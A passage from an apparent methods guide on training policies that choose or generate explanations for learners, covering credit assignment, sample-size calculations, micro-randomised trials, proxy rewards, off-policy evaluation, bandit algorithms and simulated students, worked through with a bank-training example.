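| Discounting, with γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | Recent explanations matter more |
| The full gain to each | 6 | 6 | 6 | Assignment was random, and there are enough people to average out the other explanations |
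| By topic | 5 | 1 | 0 | Each explanation helps only with its own topic |
| Learned split | estimated | estimated | estimated | Similar explanations in similar situations have similar effects |

Reinforcement learning usually assigns credit by discounting. This works well when results follow quickly, but *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that it handles delayed rewards badly. Discounting gives the least credit to the first explanation in a course, even though that explanation may have made all the later ones understandable.

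The designer can credit the full gain to each of the three explanations if they were assigned at random. The designer compares trainees who saw B for the car loan with those who saw A. Both groups saw the same mix of explanations afterwards, so the difference in their average gains is the effect of that first choice, including any help it gave with later topics. The disadvantage is noise, since gains also vary with everything else the trainees saw.

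Crediting by topic removes much of this noise, but misses any effect an explanation has on other topics. The bank can check its own data for such effects. If trainees who saw B for the car loan also did better on home-repair questions, the assumption that an explanation affects only its own topic is wrong.

A learned split uses a model to divide the late result among the earlier steps. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021) trains a neural network to predict rewards for each step that add up to the delayed reward. This worked well in simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, where the true reward was the same at every step. With people, many splits add up to the same total. Gao and colleagues narrow them down by requiring similar situations and actions to receive similar rewards. This assumption is plausible for tutoring, but nobody can observe the true split to check it.

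For most designers, the full gain is the safest starting point. The learned split becomes more attractive when there are many decisions for each test and few people.

### How many people a comparison needs

To compare two policies, a designer can assign each person to one of them and compare the average scores. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

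Here σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ (80% power).

If the bank's test scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 (25 percentage points), detecting a 5-point difference takes

2 × 7.84 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.0025 = 392 people per group

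Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,450 people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. These figures count only people who finish. If the bank lost the same share of its trainees as Chung and colleagues lost of their students, it would need to recruit about 530 per group to end up with 392. If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the pre-test removes 36% of the variance, and about 250 finishers per group are enough instead of 392.

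Many studies in education are much too small by this standard. Chung and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT experiments in which the median group had about 35 to 37 students. With 36 students per group, a study has 80% power only to detect differences of at least about 0.66 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of explanation.

Their own study found that students with the adaptive problem order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. According to the formula, detecting an effect of that size requires about 700 students per group, and they had about 385. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but significant effects in underpowered studies tend to be overestimates, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

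### Randomising each person many times

A micro-randomised trial gets more data from each participant by randomly assigning them to a condition at every decision point, rather than once for the whole study, and measuring an outcome soon after each assignment. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* for health apps, which might randomise each user hundreds or thousands of times.

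Suppose the bank asks a trainee to predict one new decision after each explanation. A single right-or-wrong answer is noisier than a whole test, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 answers after A and 1,570 after B. But a trainee who works through 40 applications gives 40 answers, so about 80 trainees would be enough, compared with 784 in the ordinary design. This assumes that their answers are otherwise roughly independent and that the explanations help different people to a similar degree.

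The result has a narrower meaning, however. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define it for yes-or-no outcomes as

effect = log(chance of success after this option now ÷ chance of success after the reference option now)

If trainees get 60% right after B and 50% right after no explanation, the effect is log(1.2), or about 0.18. This is an average over trainees with whatever earlier explanations the trial happened to give them, so it doesn't measure the difference between always showing B and never explaining anything. A trainee who has seen B 30 times may get little from seeing it again. The method also assumes that one trainee's explanation doesn't affect another's answers, which fails if trainees discuss the explanations with each other.

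The reward also depends on how long after the explanation the user's understanding is measured. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) warns that an intervention's effect can fade if the wait is long, and may not have appeared yet if the wait is short. A short wait may also favour explanations that give away the answer to the next question.

Louie and colleagues used the design in a class of 25 students, who practised therapy conversations with simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, a median of seven times per student. Students gave their highest rating, 5.90 out of 7, to the activity that combined AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks they had made. They gave 4.61 to reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In the conversation after the top-rated activity, though,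 they used good questions less, which was one of four skills that a classifier scored. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques. The drop could also be due to chance, since they tested several skills and activities.

The name "micro-randomised" can mislead, since *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) uses it for small ordinary trials run by teachers, who don't reassign each student repeatedly. Conversely, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial that did reassign students repeatedly, by randomly assigning each tutoring session to a human tutor or a supervised AI.

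### Quick proxies or late tests

A proxy reward is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome the designer cares about, such as whether a student gets the current question right on the second try. Adak and colleagues, whose October 2026 review covers about 88 studies of language-model tutors, describe the choice as a trade-off. Frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game. Delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisier, and researchers often have to estimate them with simulated students. Of the 88 studies, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, ten measured learning in people, and only one measured transfer or delayed retention. (Many of the others didn't set out to show that people learned.)

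Data from Schmucker and colleagues' biology course show how much easier it is to learn from a proxy. Their average figures, put into the sample-size formula, give a rough estimate of how many students must see each form of help to distinguish the best from the worst.

| Outcome | Gap between best and worst help | Variance | Students per form of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | about 65 |
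| Ability estimate for the whole session | 0.302 | 3.621 | about 620 |
| Session completed successfully | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 750 |

These numbers are optimistic, because a policy has to tell the best option from the second best, and that gap is smaller.

In their data, training on the proxy also raised ability estimates less than training on ability directly. For 178 questions, the choice of help made a detectable difference to the ability estimate. On these, choosing help at random gave an average estimate of 0.146. A policy trained on second tries raised it to 0.250, and one trained directly on ability raised it to 0.332, so the proxy captured a little over half of the available improvement. For most of the other questions, there was too little data to do better than the proxy. Schmucker and colleagues therefore choose the reward separately for each question. Their algorithm uses a reward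 that combines the second try with ability if a statistical test shows that this leads to a clearly better choice, and otherwise uses the second try alone.

A proxy can also be almost unrelated to the outcome. In Gao and colleagues' tutoring system, students earned a point for each problem on which they scored at least 80%, whether or not they had used hints. They earned nothing if the system showed them the solution, even if they could have solved the problem themselves. The correlation between these points and the gain from one exam to the next was between 0.03 and 0.18 in each of five academic years. Using the points as the reward would therefore have done little to train a policy to improve exam results.

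One remedy is to give a smaller reward for success that depended on help. *SocraticPO* (2026), which trains a language model as the student, reduces the reward for a correct answer that comes only after guidance, so the student gains more by solving the problem alone. With human users, asking questions they must answer without help serves the same purpose more directly.

Chung and colleagues used both kinds of measurement. Their algorithm chose problems using quick signals, such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, and they used the exam only to judge the finished system. This works only if the designer runs the later test and is willing to reject a policy that fails it.

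### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do, using records that a different policy produced. It lets a designer discard bad policies before anyone has to use them. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done:

estimated value = average of (new policy's probability of the explanation shown ÷ old policy's probability of it) × reward

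If the bank chose between A, B and nothing with equal probability, and the new policy would always show B, each record with B gets a weight of 3 and the rest get a weight of 0. Only a third of the records then count toward the estimate, which is acceptable. The bank needs to know the old probabilities, and every choice the new policy might make must have had a nonzero probability under the old one.

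With a series of decisions, the weights multiply. If a system chose at random between three kinds of help on each of 12 problems, only one student in 531,441 (3¹²) would have received exactly the help a given fixed policy would choose. Splitting the final result into a reward for each step reduces this problem, because each reward then depends only on the weights up to that step. So the crediting rule also affects how well the old records can be used.

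Gao and colleagues tested this using four years of records from 1,148 students. From these records, they estimated the average exam gain under four policies that the university then used with 140 students in the fifth year. They compared their learned split with two simpler rules: putting the whole gain on the last problem, or using the points for each problem and adding the remainder at the end. With importance sampling, the average error was 0.57 for the learned split and 0.70 for the better of the simple rules. The learned split also ordered the policies more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.47.

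The learned split was less successful at picking the best policy. It led to a better first choice than both simple rules with only one of the four estimation methods tried. With four policies and about 35 students on each, even the "true" values were uncertain, so the results are encouraging but limited evidence for the method.

The problem is far easier when each reward follows a single decision. Using records of randomly chosen actions, Schmucker and colleagues estimated that a learned policy would raise the share of correct second tries in biology by about 11 percentage points. In live use, the rise was about 10 points, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

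### When assignment depends on earlier results

If a study assigns explanations at random throughout, many people keep getting the worse one after the evidence has started to point against it. A bandit algorithm shifts people towards the better option as results come in. Thompson sampling, a common version, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the option with the highest draw. Bandit algorithms help people during the study but make the data harder to analyse.

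Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, simulated students in two teaching conditions to measure how adaptive assignment affects statistical tests. They chose sample sizes that gave ordinary random assignment 80% power. With Thompson sampling, power fell to 57% for yes-or-no outcomes and 49% for numerical scores, mainly because too few students were assigned to the worse condition to estimate its effect precisely. Doubling the number of students raised power to 79% and 69%. When the two conditions were equally good, standard tests produced false positives in 9.4% of experiments with Thompson sampling, compared with 5.0% under ordinary assignment.

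The estimates were also biased. For numerical scores, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations appeared as 0.30 on average. Suppose B is as good as A but its first few trainees happen to do badly. The algorithm then shows B less often, so few new scores come in to correct its low average. The same can happen to A, so whichever option falls behind tends to look worse than it is, and the gap between them looks too large.

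The problem gets worse if the kind of student changes over time. If weaker students start an exercise first and stronger ones later, an option that the algorithm favours later will look better because of who received it. Rafferty and colleagues found that this order raised the false-alarm rate further.

Starting with optimistic expectations about both options helped somewhat, because the algorithm then tried both for longer. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) combines adaptive assignment with uniform random assignment, and the random part gives the designer data suitable for ordinary statistics. None of this solves the problem of delay. If the only reward is an exam in five months, an adaptive algorithm has nothing to adapt to until the course is over.

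### Giving people explanations expected to be worse

Random assignment is easiest to justify when nobody knows which explanation is better, and designers may know less about this than they think. Schmucker and colleagues describe a biology question for which experts had written several forms of help. About 26% of students got the second try right after seeing one particular hint or a list of definitions, compared with 31% of students who received no help. Without the experiment, students could have kept receiving these forms of help indefinitely.

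Giving people an explanation that the designer expects to be worse is harder to justify. An adaptive algorithm reduces the number who get it. Rafferty and colleagues found that a bandit experiment, even when it has to be larger, can assign fewer students to the worse condition than the usual approach of running a short ordinary experiment and then choosing one condition for everyone else. But a designer who already has good evidence against an explanation should leave it out. Including "no explanation" as a condition is easier to defend if people would otherwise get none.

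The tutoring studies had other safeguards. An ethics board approved Gao and colleagues' study, students chose whether to take part, and a departmental committee checked that the system did not put their academic results at risk. Chung and colleagues' study also had ethics approval and informed consent. All its students had the same lessons and chatbot and had to complete a minimum number of problems at each of the harder levels, so no student's course depended entirely on the algorithm.

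The bank could run its experiment on old applications, where a poor explanation can't cause anyone to be refused a loan, and give every trainee the best explanations afterwards. It should also calculate the sample size it needs beforehand. With 40 trainees per group, it would probably miss a 5-point difference, and some trainees would have been given worse explanations without the bank learning which explanations were worse.

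## Using simulated users in place of people

Comparing two explanations at the bank would take 784 trainees. A learning algorithm may have to try thousands of explanations, and many of its early choices are close to random. Most designers therefore train the policy on a simulated user, a model that receives the explanation and answers the test that determines the reward. People provide the data for building the simulator and, ideally, test the finished policy.

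*EdNet* (2019), which describes a large collection of students' answers, said that most tutoring policies were trained on simulated students because of the cost of testing on real ones. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), developers of language-model tutors have the same problem, and they either prompt a model to play the student or ask experts to do it. The paper adds that it is hard to know whether the resulting tutor is reliable without thoroughly checking the simulated students.

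### An early example: when to use jargon

*Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2014) describes the whole process for a system that gave spoken instructions for setting up home broadband. The system could refer to each of 13 objects by a technical name ("broadband filter") or a description ("small white box"). Technical names are quicker for experts but can confuse novices, and the system had no information about the user's expertise at the start of a conversation.

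They first collected data with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does part of the work of a seemingly automatic system, in this case only interpreting what users said. Twelve people set up the connection, six given technical names throughout and six given descriptions. Before and after the task, the experimenter read out the technical names and asked people to point to the objects.

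Janarthanam and Lemon then built a simulated user from these results. It had five possible knowledge profiles, ranging from a novice who knew one name to an expert who knew them all. When it heard a difficult name it didn't know, it asked for clarification 85% of the time. It always learned a name that the system clarified. Without clarification, it had a 55% chance of learning a name after hearing it once, and always learned it after hearing it twice.

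Finally, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 simulated conversations. They said using people would be expensive, and that people would find it frustrating to talk to a system that still chooses at random. The reward measured how often the system's wording suited what the user knew at the start, so it didn't measure whether the user understood the explanation.

The policy learned to begin with technical names, since users' questions showed what they knew. It also learned to generalise, so if a user had to ask what an Ethernet cable was, the policy described the Ethernet socket instead of naming it.

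In the evaluation, 19 real people used the learned policy and 17 used a hand-written rule that gave each object's technical name until the user asked about it, then switched to a description.

| | Simulated users: rule | Simulated users: learned policy | Real users: rule | Real users: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable wording | 75% | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Minutes taken | 9.15 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.98 |
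| Normalised learning gain | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Task completed | not measured | not measured | 85% | 99% |

With real users, the learned policy was significantly better on wording, time and task completion. The two groups did not differ significantly in learning gain or in any of their ratings of the system.

Janarthanam and Lemon conclude that results from simulation can transfer to real users. This was true for wording and time, where the simulator correctly predicted which policy would do better. But it also predicted that the rule would teach users far more technical names, which did not happen with people. One possible reason is that the simulator assumed everyone remembers a name after hearing it twice. The mix of novices and experts may also have differed. Janarthanam and Lemon suggest learning gain as a reward for tutoring systems. With that reward, training on this simulator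 could have produced a policy that used more jargon to teach names real users might not have learned.

### The main kinds of simulated user

Statistical models are the simplest kind. The Rasch model, common in educational testing, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In a Rasch model, a student whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Such models take little compute to run but can predict improvements that the data don't support. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluates a policy that used a Rasch model to choose the difficulty of students' problems. Based on the model's predictions, the policy's estimated value was 0.787, compared with 0.641 for the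 tutoring system that produced the records. But when the researchers reweighted the real students' records, the estimate was only 0.537. The tutoring system had hardly varied the difficulty, so the records aren't enough to determine how well harder problems would have worked.

Knowledge-tracing models update an estimate of what a student knows after every answer. The classic version uses four probabilities for each skill: that the student already knows it, that they learn it at each attempt, that they slip (get a question wrong despite knowing the skill) and that they guess correctly. After a correct answer, the new estimate is

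known × (1 − slip) ÷ (known × (1 − slip) + (1 − known) × guess)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a trainee knows how the bank's model treats missed payments. If a trainee who knows this has a 10% chance of slipping, and one who doesn't has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, one correct prediction raises the estimate to 55%. A 10% chance of learning at each attempt then raises it to 59%.

This calculation does not use the explanation. To choose between explanations A and B, the bank could estimate a separate chance of learning for each from its exploratory records, but those estimates would not help it judge a newly written explanation. Some recent versions do take the tutor's text as input, but they predict only whether the student's answer will be correct, not what the answer will be.

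A language model prompted to play a student has trouble behaving as if it doesn't know things. It may solve problems that are too hard for the student it is playing, or overact and fail problems the student could solve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real people using AI assistants. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little genuine uncertainty and tended to work around the assistant's errors without objecting. If a simulated student behaved this way, training could reward an explanation that would leave a real student confused. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends specifying what the simulated student can and cannot access, and how teaching should change its behaviour. This makes the failures easier to detect, but a prompt alone may not prevent them.

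Another option is to use a weaker language model that can't solve the problems. Its parameters stay frozen while the explainer trains, and the explainer's reward is how much the weaker model improves after reading the explanation. Researchers have trained tutors with frozen student models like this. The student's errors don't have to be faked, but they may differ from the errors people make. In Hong and Roth's test, for example, language models and people often gave different answers.

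A simulator can also learn from one person's records. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write messages that a language model judge could not distinguish from a particular person's. They had to cap the reward because, in early runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. In a test, 360 human judges mistook the simulator's chat messages for the real person's 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time.

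This is impressive, but it may not hold for whole conversations. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a new simulator raised the best score for resemblance to real users from 14.1% to 46.2%, but real conversations still scored over 30 percentage points higher. Sounding like a particular person is also no evidence that a simulator learns from explanations the way that person would.

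### StudentSim: simulating individual students

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to build simulators that both make a student's mistakes and respond to teaching. They simulated 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English as a second language and 15 maths students. They measured two things:

- Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator's answers match the student's own unaided answers, including the mistakes.
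- Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the right answer after reading a tutor's comment on the student's wrong answer.

A tutor's training reward depends on whether the simulated student responds to the tutor's comments and whether it makes the mistakes real students make. If the simulator ignores comments, good and bad comments earn the same reward. If it responds to comments but makes the wrong mistakes, the tutor learns to correct errors that real students don't make.

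One student usually leaves too few records to train a model. The median learner in the English database had written three essays. Yang and colleagues therefore first trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on the records of many students in a subject, including 100,000 records from 100 chess players. They then trained a separate copy on each student's own records, which numbered 1,000 for a chess player, 153 for a maths student and 73 for an English learner. A fifth of the records included a tutor's comment and the correct answer.

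In chess, replacing the pooled records with repeated copies of one player's records reduced fidelity from 0.51 to 0.46 and responsiveness from 0.90 to 0.83. In a separate chess test of the first stage, leaving out the tutor's comments reduced responsiveness from 0.86 to 0.17.

StudentSim was compared with GPT-5.4 prompted to act as each student. In chess, it was also compared with Maia2, a model trained on human games to predict the moves of players with a given rating.

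| | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 | Maia2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: fidelity | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Chess: responsiveness | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| English: fidelity | 0.56 | 0.51 | – |
| English: responsiveness | 0.64 | 0.60 | – |
| Maths: fidelity | 0.64 | 0.61 | – |
| Maths: responsiveness | 0.92 | 0.71 | – |

StudentSim was best on every measure. In chess, it predicted the player's actual move in 51% of positions from later games. Its prompt included Maia2's five most likely moves and GPT-5.4's did not, so its gain of about six points over Maia2 is a better guide to what the training added than its lead over GPT-5.4. Maia2 doesn't take text as input, so its responsiveness score shows only how often it picked the right move without help.

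StudentSim scored 0.64 for maths fidelity, which measures how often it picked the answer, out of four, that the student had given. Students had been right in 71% of the test records, so a program that solved every problem correctly, with no model of the student, would have scored 0.71. A separate score for the questions students got wrong would be more informative, because a tutor has to correct those errors.

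The responsiveness score has a different weakness. It compares the simulator's new answer with the correct answer, not with what the real student did after reading the comment. In chess and maths, no real reactions were available, because language models had written the comments and no student had seen them. A simulator with a perfect score therefore behaves like an ideal student who understands every hint. Yang and colleagues argue that this is a suitable target, because the tutor has to find out whether its guidance leads where it was meant to. They leave the comparison with real students' reactions to future studies.

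The chess simulator found the right move 99.6% of the time when the comment diagnosed the error and gave the correction, but only 76% of the time when the comment contained guiding questions. Real players might well show a similar difference in the short term. But rewarding a tutor only for the simulator's next move would encourage it to give the answer away.

### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

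Yang and colleagues then used the chess simulator to train a tutor, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the tutor saw a position and a real player's wrong move, and wrote a comment. The frozen simulator read the comment and chose a new move. A chess engine had already rated the moves in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the basic reward was

reward = tanh(improvement ÷ 500)

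with the improvement limited to 1,500 centipawns in either direction. An improvement worth one pawn earns about 0.20, and one worth five pawns earns 0.76. Beyond that the curve flattens, so a few decisive positions can't dominate the training. The simulator was the pooled version from the first stage, so the experiment did not test the simulators of individual players.

The full reward multiplied this number by two others. One reduced the reward for comments that described the board wrongly, and the other for comments that strayed from the Socratic style of teaching through questions.

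Eight competitive chess players compared the resulting tutor with the same model before reinforcement learning and with a version trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. They did not know which tutor had written each comment. The study collected 74 sets of ratings.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | Trained with StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with no seriously misleading error | 76% | 72% | 91% |
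| Quality of guidance (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Suited to a student who prefers Socratic teaching (1–5) | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures, but the biggest improvements were in accuracy and Socratic style, which its reward encouraged directly through the two extra numbers. The reward based on GPT-5.4 had neither number, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a better simulated student. Guidance quality, which neither number targeted directly, differed by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues count the extra numbers as an advantage of their simulator, because they calculate them from its internal activity, and GPT-5.4's internal activity isn't available.

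The experts rated the guidance, but nobody tested whether chess players learned from it. Expert approval is weak evidence of learning, since experts wrote the biology hint that Schmucker and colleagues found to be worse than no help.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

When an explanation is meant to help users understand a model, a simulated user may be able to predict the model's outputs without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with text classifiers, such as ones that identify a person's profession from a short biography or the emotion in a comment. The simulated users were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters. In the main set-up, the simulator saw 20 texts and the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts.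 The classifier was wrong on about half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

In one condition, the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, with no examples or explanations. It still scored over 70% on several datasets, so it must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on them (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the texts that misled the classifier often misled the simulator in the same way.

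Poché and colleagues tried explanations in the form of lists of influential words, written reasons, and broader concepts that the classifier appeared to use. With three of the four simulators, the explanations gave gains that were small compared with the variation between settings, but the pattern reversed with the fourth. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods gave an average score of 71.2%.

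Despite these results, the simulators may have made some use of the explanations. The gains were clearest for easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helped less. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might also make better use of explanations.

If the label names are hidden and the simulator is given only "Class 1" and "Class 2", it can't answer from general knowledge alone. But a policy trained on this reward could learn to reveal the names instead of explaining the classifier. Poché and colleagues found that, with the names hidden, an "explanation" that simply gave each label's real name beat every other concept-based method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

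The bank could have the same problem, because a language model trained on a lot of text about lending can predict many loan decisions from the application alone. Suppose it scores 80% with no explanation, 81% with explanation A and 82% with explanation B. Subtracting the 80% stops the simulator's prior knowledge from inflating the reward, but A and B still differ by only one point. On a 20-question test, that is a fifth of one question, so the policy would be trained mostly on noise.

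Designers usually compare the simulator's score with and without an explanation. They can also swap in an explanation from an unrelated case. If the score stays the same, the simulator isn't using the explanation's content. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the model's errors in the test, choosing tasks that can't easily be solved with general knowledge, and comparing every method with one that only leaks the label.

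Simulators can also respond too strongly, as in Hong and Roth's study, where language models gained far more from explanations than people did.

### Checks before using a simulator as the reward

Adak and colleagues point out that a simulator can be valid for one purpose but not another, and that giving it a more detailed description of a student doesn't make it accurate. A simulator that supplies a comprehension reward has to predict which explanations will help people most, and a designer can check whether it does.

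1. Compare the simulator's unaided answers with those of real users who were not in its training data. Report the questions that people got wrong separately, and include the score of a model that simply solves the task.
2. Give the simulator the same explanations that people received under random assignment, and compare the gains. The simulator should at least rank the explanations in the same order.
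3. Remove the explanation, then replace it with an unrelated one. The gain should disappear both times.
4. Try an explanation that contains a mistake, and one that gives only the answer. If either earns a high reward, change the simulator or the test.
5. Evaluate the trained policy on simulators that it was not trained on.
6. Repeat the second check with explanations from the finished policy.

The second check is the most important. Suppose A raised scores by 5 points among the bank's trainees and B raised them by 20. A simulator that gains 12 points from A and 30 from B exaggerates both effects, but it would still train the policy to choose B. A simulator that gains 15 from A and 14 from B would train it to choose A. The bank can use its exploratory records for this comparison if it holds out some trainees' data when building the simulator. Janarthanam and Lemon's simulator would have passed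 this check for suitable wording but failed it for learning gain.

*PEARL* (2026) gives an example of the fifth check. With each of three simulated students, its Socratic tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the model it started from, so the improvement is less likely to have depended on one simulator's quirks. But the scores measured the quality of the tutoring, not what people learned, and different simulators may share faults.

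The last check is necessary because training favours whatever the simulator overvalues. A simulator that was accurate about A and B may be wrong about an explanation that nobody had written when the bank first checked the simulator. The bank should therefore reserve a group of trainees for this test before training starts.

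## Learning which ready-made explanation to show

In the simplest version of the task, people or software produce the explanations in advance and the policy only chooses among them. The designer can check every explanation for errors before a user sees it, and a policy with three options needs far less data than one that writes its own text. But the policy can never do better than the best of the prepared explanations.

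### Building the menu

Experts wrote the menus in Schmucker and colleagues' science courses. Most menus had three to seven options, which could include short hints, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the removal of a wrong answer, the first letter of the right answer, and no help. No option was best for every question. For multiple-choice biology questions, the learned policy chose a paragraph for 51% of questions, the removal of a wrong answer for 27%, and a hint for 11%. If students had always been shown a paragraph, an estimated 61.5% of second tries would have been correct, compared with 67.3% under the learned policy.

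Users can also write the explanations that the system chooses from. Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *AXIS*, asked 150 crowd workers to solve four maths problems and explain the answers to themselves. The system showed some of these explanations to later workers. It kept an explanation only if it was longer than 60 characters, the writer claimed above-average knowledge of such problems, and the writer thought it likely to help others. This filter left 9 to 12 of the 60 to 72 explanations written for each problem.

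Experts can help shorten a menu, but they may not know which option will work best. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, built a system to present a neural network's predictions of which heart-failure patients would die within a year. Three doctors removed the kinds of evidence they thought unlikely to increase trust. The researchers arranged the rest into eight sequences about the network in general and six about individual patients. Thirty machine-learning experts predicted how confident doctors would be after seeing each sequence. Among the general sequences, they expected the one with everything except the training method to do best, but the 14 doctors in the study gave four others higher average ratings. The longest sequence did worse than some shorter ones. With so few doctors, these rankings are uncertain, but they are a reason to test a menu on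 its intended users.

Each explanation needs its own data, so offering many to choose from can be worse than offering a few. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, covering 2,923 questions, in which a bandit with an average of 6.5 observations per explanation did only slightly better than random choice. A designer with limited data can concentrate on the questions that produce the most wrong answers. In the biology course, 15.4% of the questions accounted for 80% of the wrong answers.

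### One bandit update by hand

Suppose the bank's menu has three explanations: A (the main factors), B (a contrasting application) and C (a glossary). After each explanation, the trainee predicts, without help, the model's decision on a new application. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if not. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) recommends this kind of quick reward, as long as the follow-up question separates stronger students from weaker ones and its results correlate strongly with course outcomes.

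For right-or-wrong rewards, Thompson sampling usually represents the plausible success rates of each explanation with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). If the algorithm starts with no opinion, a is one plus the number of right predictions and b is one plus the number of wrong ones. The average of the distribution is a ÷ (a + b). Suppose the bank has these results so far:

| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Distribution | Average | Chance of being shown next |
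|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 25% |
| B | 7 | 3 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 53% |
| C | 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 22% |

For the next trainee, the algorithm draws 0.55 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.71 for C, so it shows C, which had the highest draw. Although C has the lowest average, its true success rate is still very uncertain after only two results, so high draws for it are fairly common.

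The trainee's prediction is wrong, so the algorithm adds one to C's count of wrong predictions. This changes C's distribution to Beta(2, 3) and its average to 0.40. The distributions for A and B stay the same. The chance of showing C next falls from 22% to 10%, while A's rises to 29% and B's to 61%. If the prediction had been right, C's distribution would have changed to Beta(3, 2), with an average of 0.60 and a 34% chance of being shown next.

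Williams and colleagues used the same method with helpfulness ratings out of ten. The algorithm treated each rating as ten results, so a rating of 7 counted as seven successes and three failures. Each new explanation started at Beta(19, 1), as if two users had already rated it 9 and 10. This high starting estimate made the algorithm try new explanations, and it fell quickly when ratings were low. Two ratings of 5 changed the distribution to Beta(29, 11) and lowered the expected rating from 9.5 to 7.25. Counting one person's opinion as ten results can make the algorithm too confident too early.

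The choice of reward can also change which explanation ranks best, as in Schmucker and colleagues' biology question where one hint did worse than no help. Of the students who read a paragraph about membrane proteins, 77% got the second try right, compared with 69% of those who saw a different hint, that "mono-" means single. But students who saw the "mono-" hint had a higher average ability estimate at the end of the session (0.20 against 0.09). The difference in ability could easily be chance, even with more than 900 students seeing each form of help.

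### What to put in the state

The algorithm in the example ignores who the trainee is and which application they are looking at. A policy can adapt to both by using the user's past answers, an estimate of what they know, and facts about the case, such as the model's uncertainty.

Past answers are most useful when they show what kind of mistake the user makes. An overall score of 60% suggests that a trainee needs help, but a record of correct predictions about car loans and wrong ones about business loans also suggests which explanation to show. New users have no record, so the system may need to collect some answers first. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a study of navigation tasks in which people first completed a training task and two calibration tasks. These tasks included every type of explanation, so the system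 could observe each person's preferences and behaviour before personalising.

Each addition to the state increases the data needed. Suppose the bank distinguishes three bands of test score and two levels of model confidence. With three explanations for each of the six resulting states, there are 18 success rates to estimate. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 answers per explanation, so the bank would need about 4,700 answers to compare the three explanations overall, but about 28,000 to compare them separately in every state.

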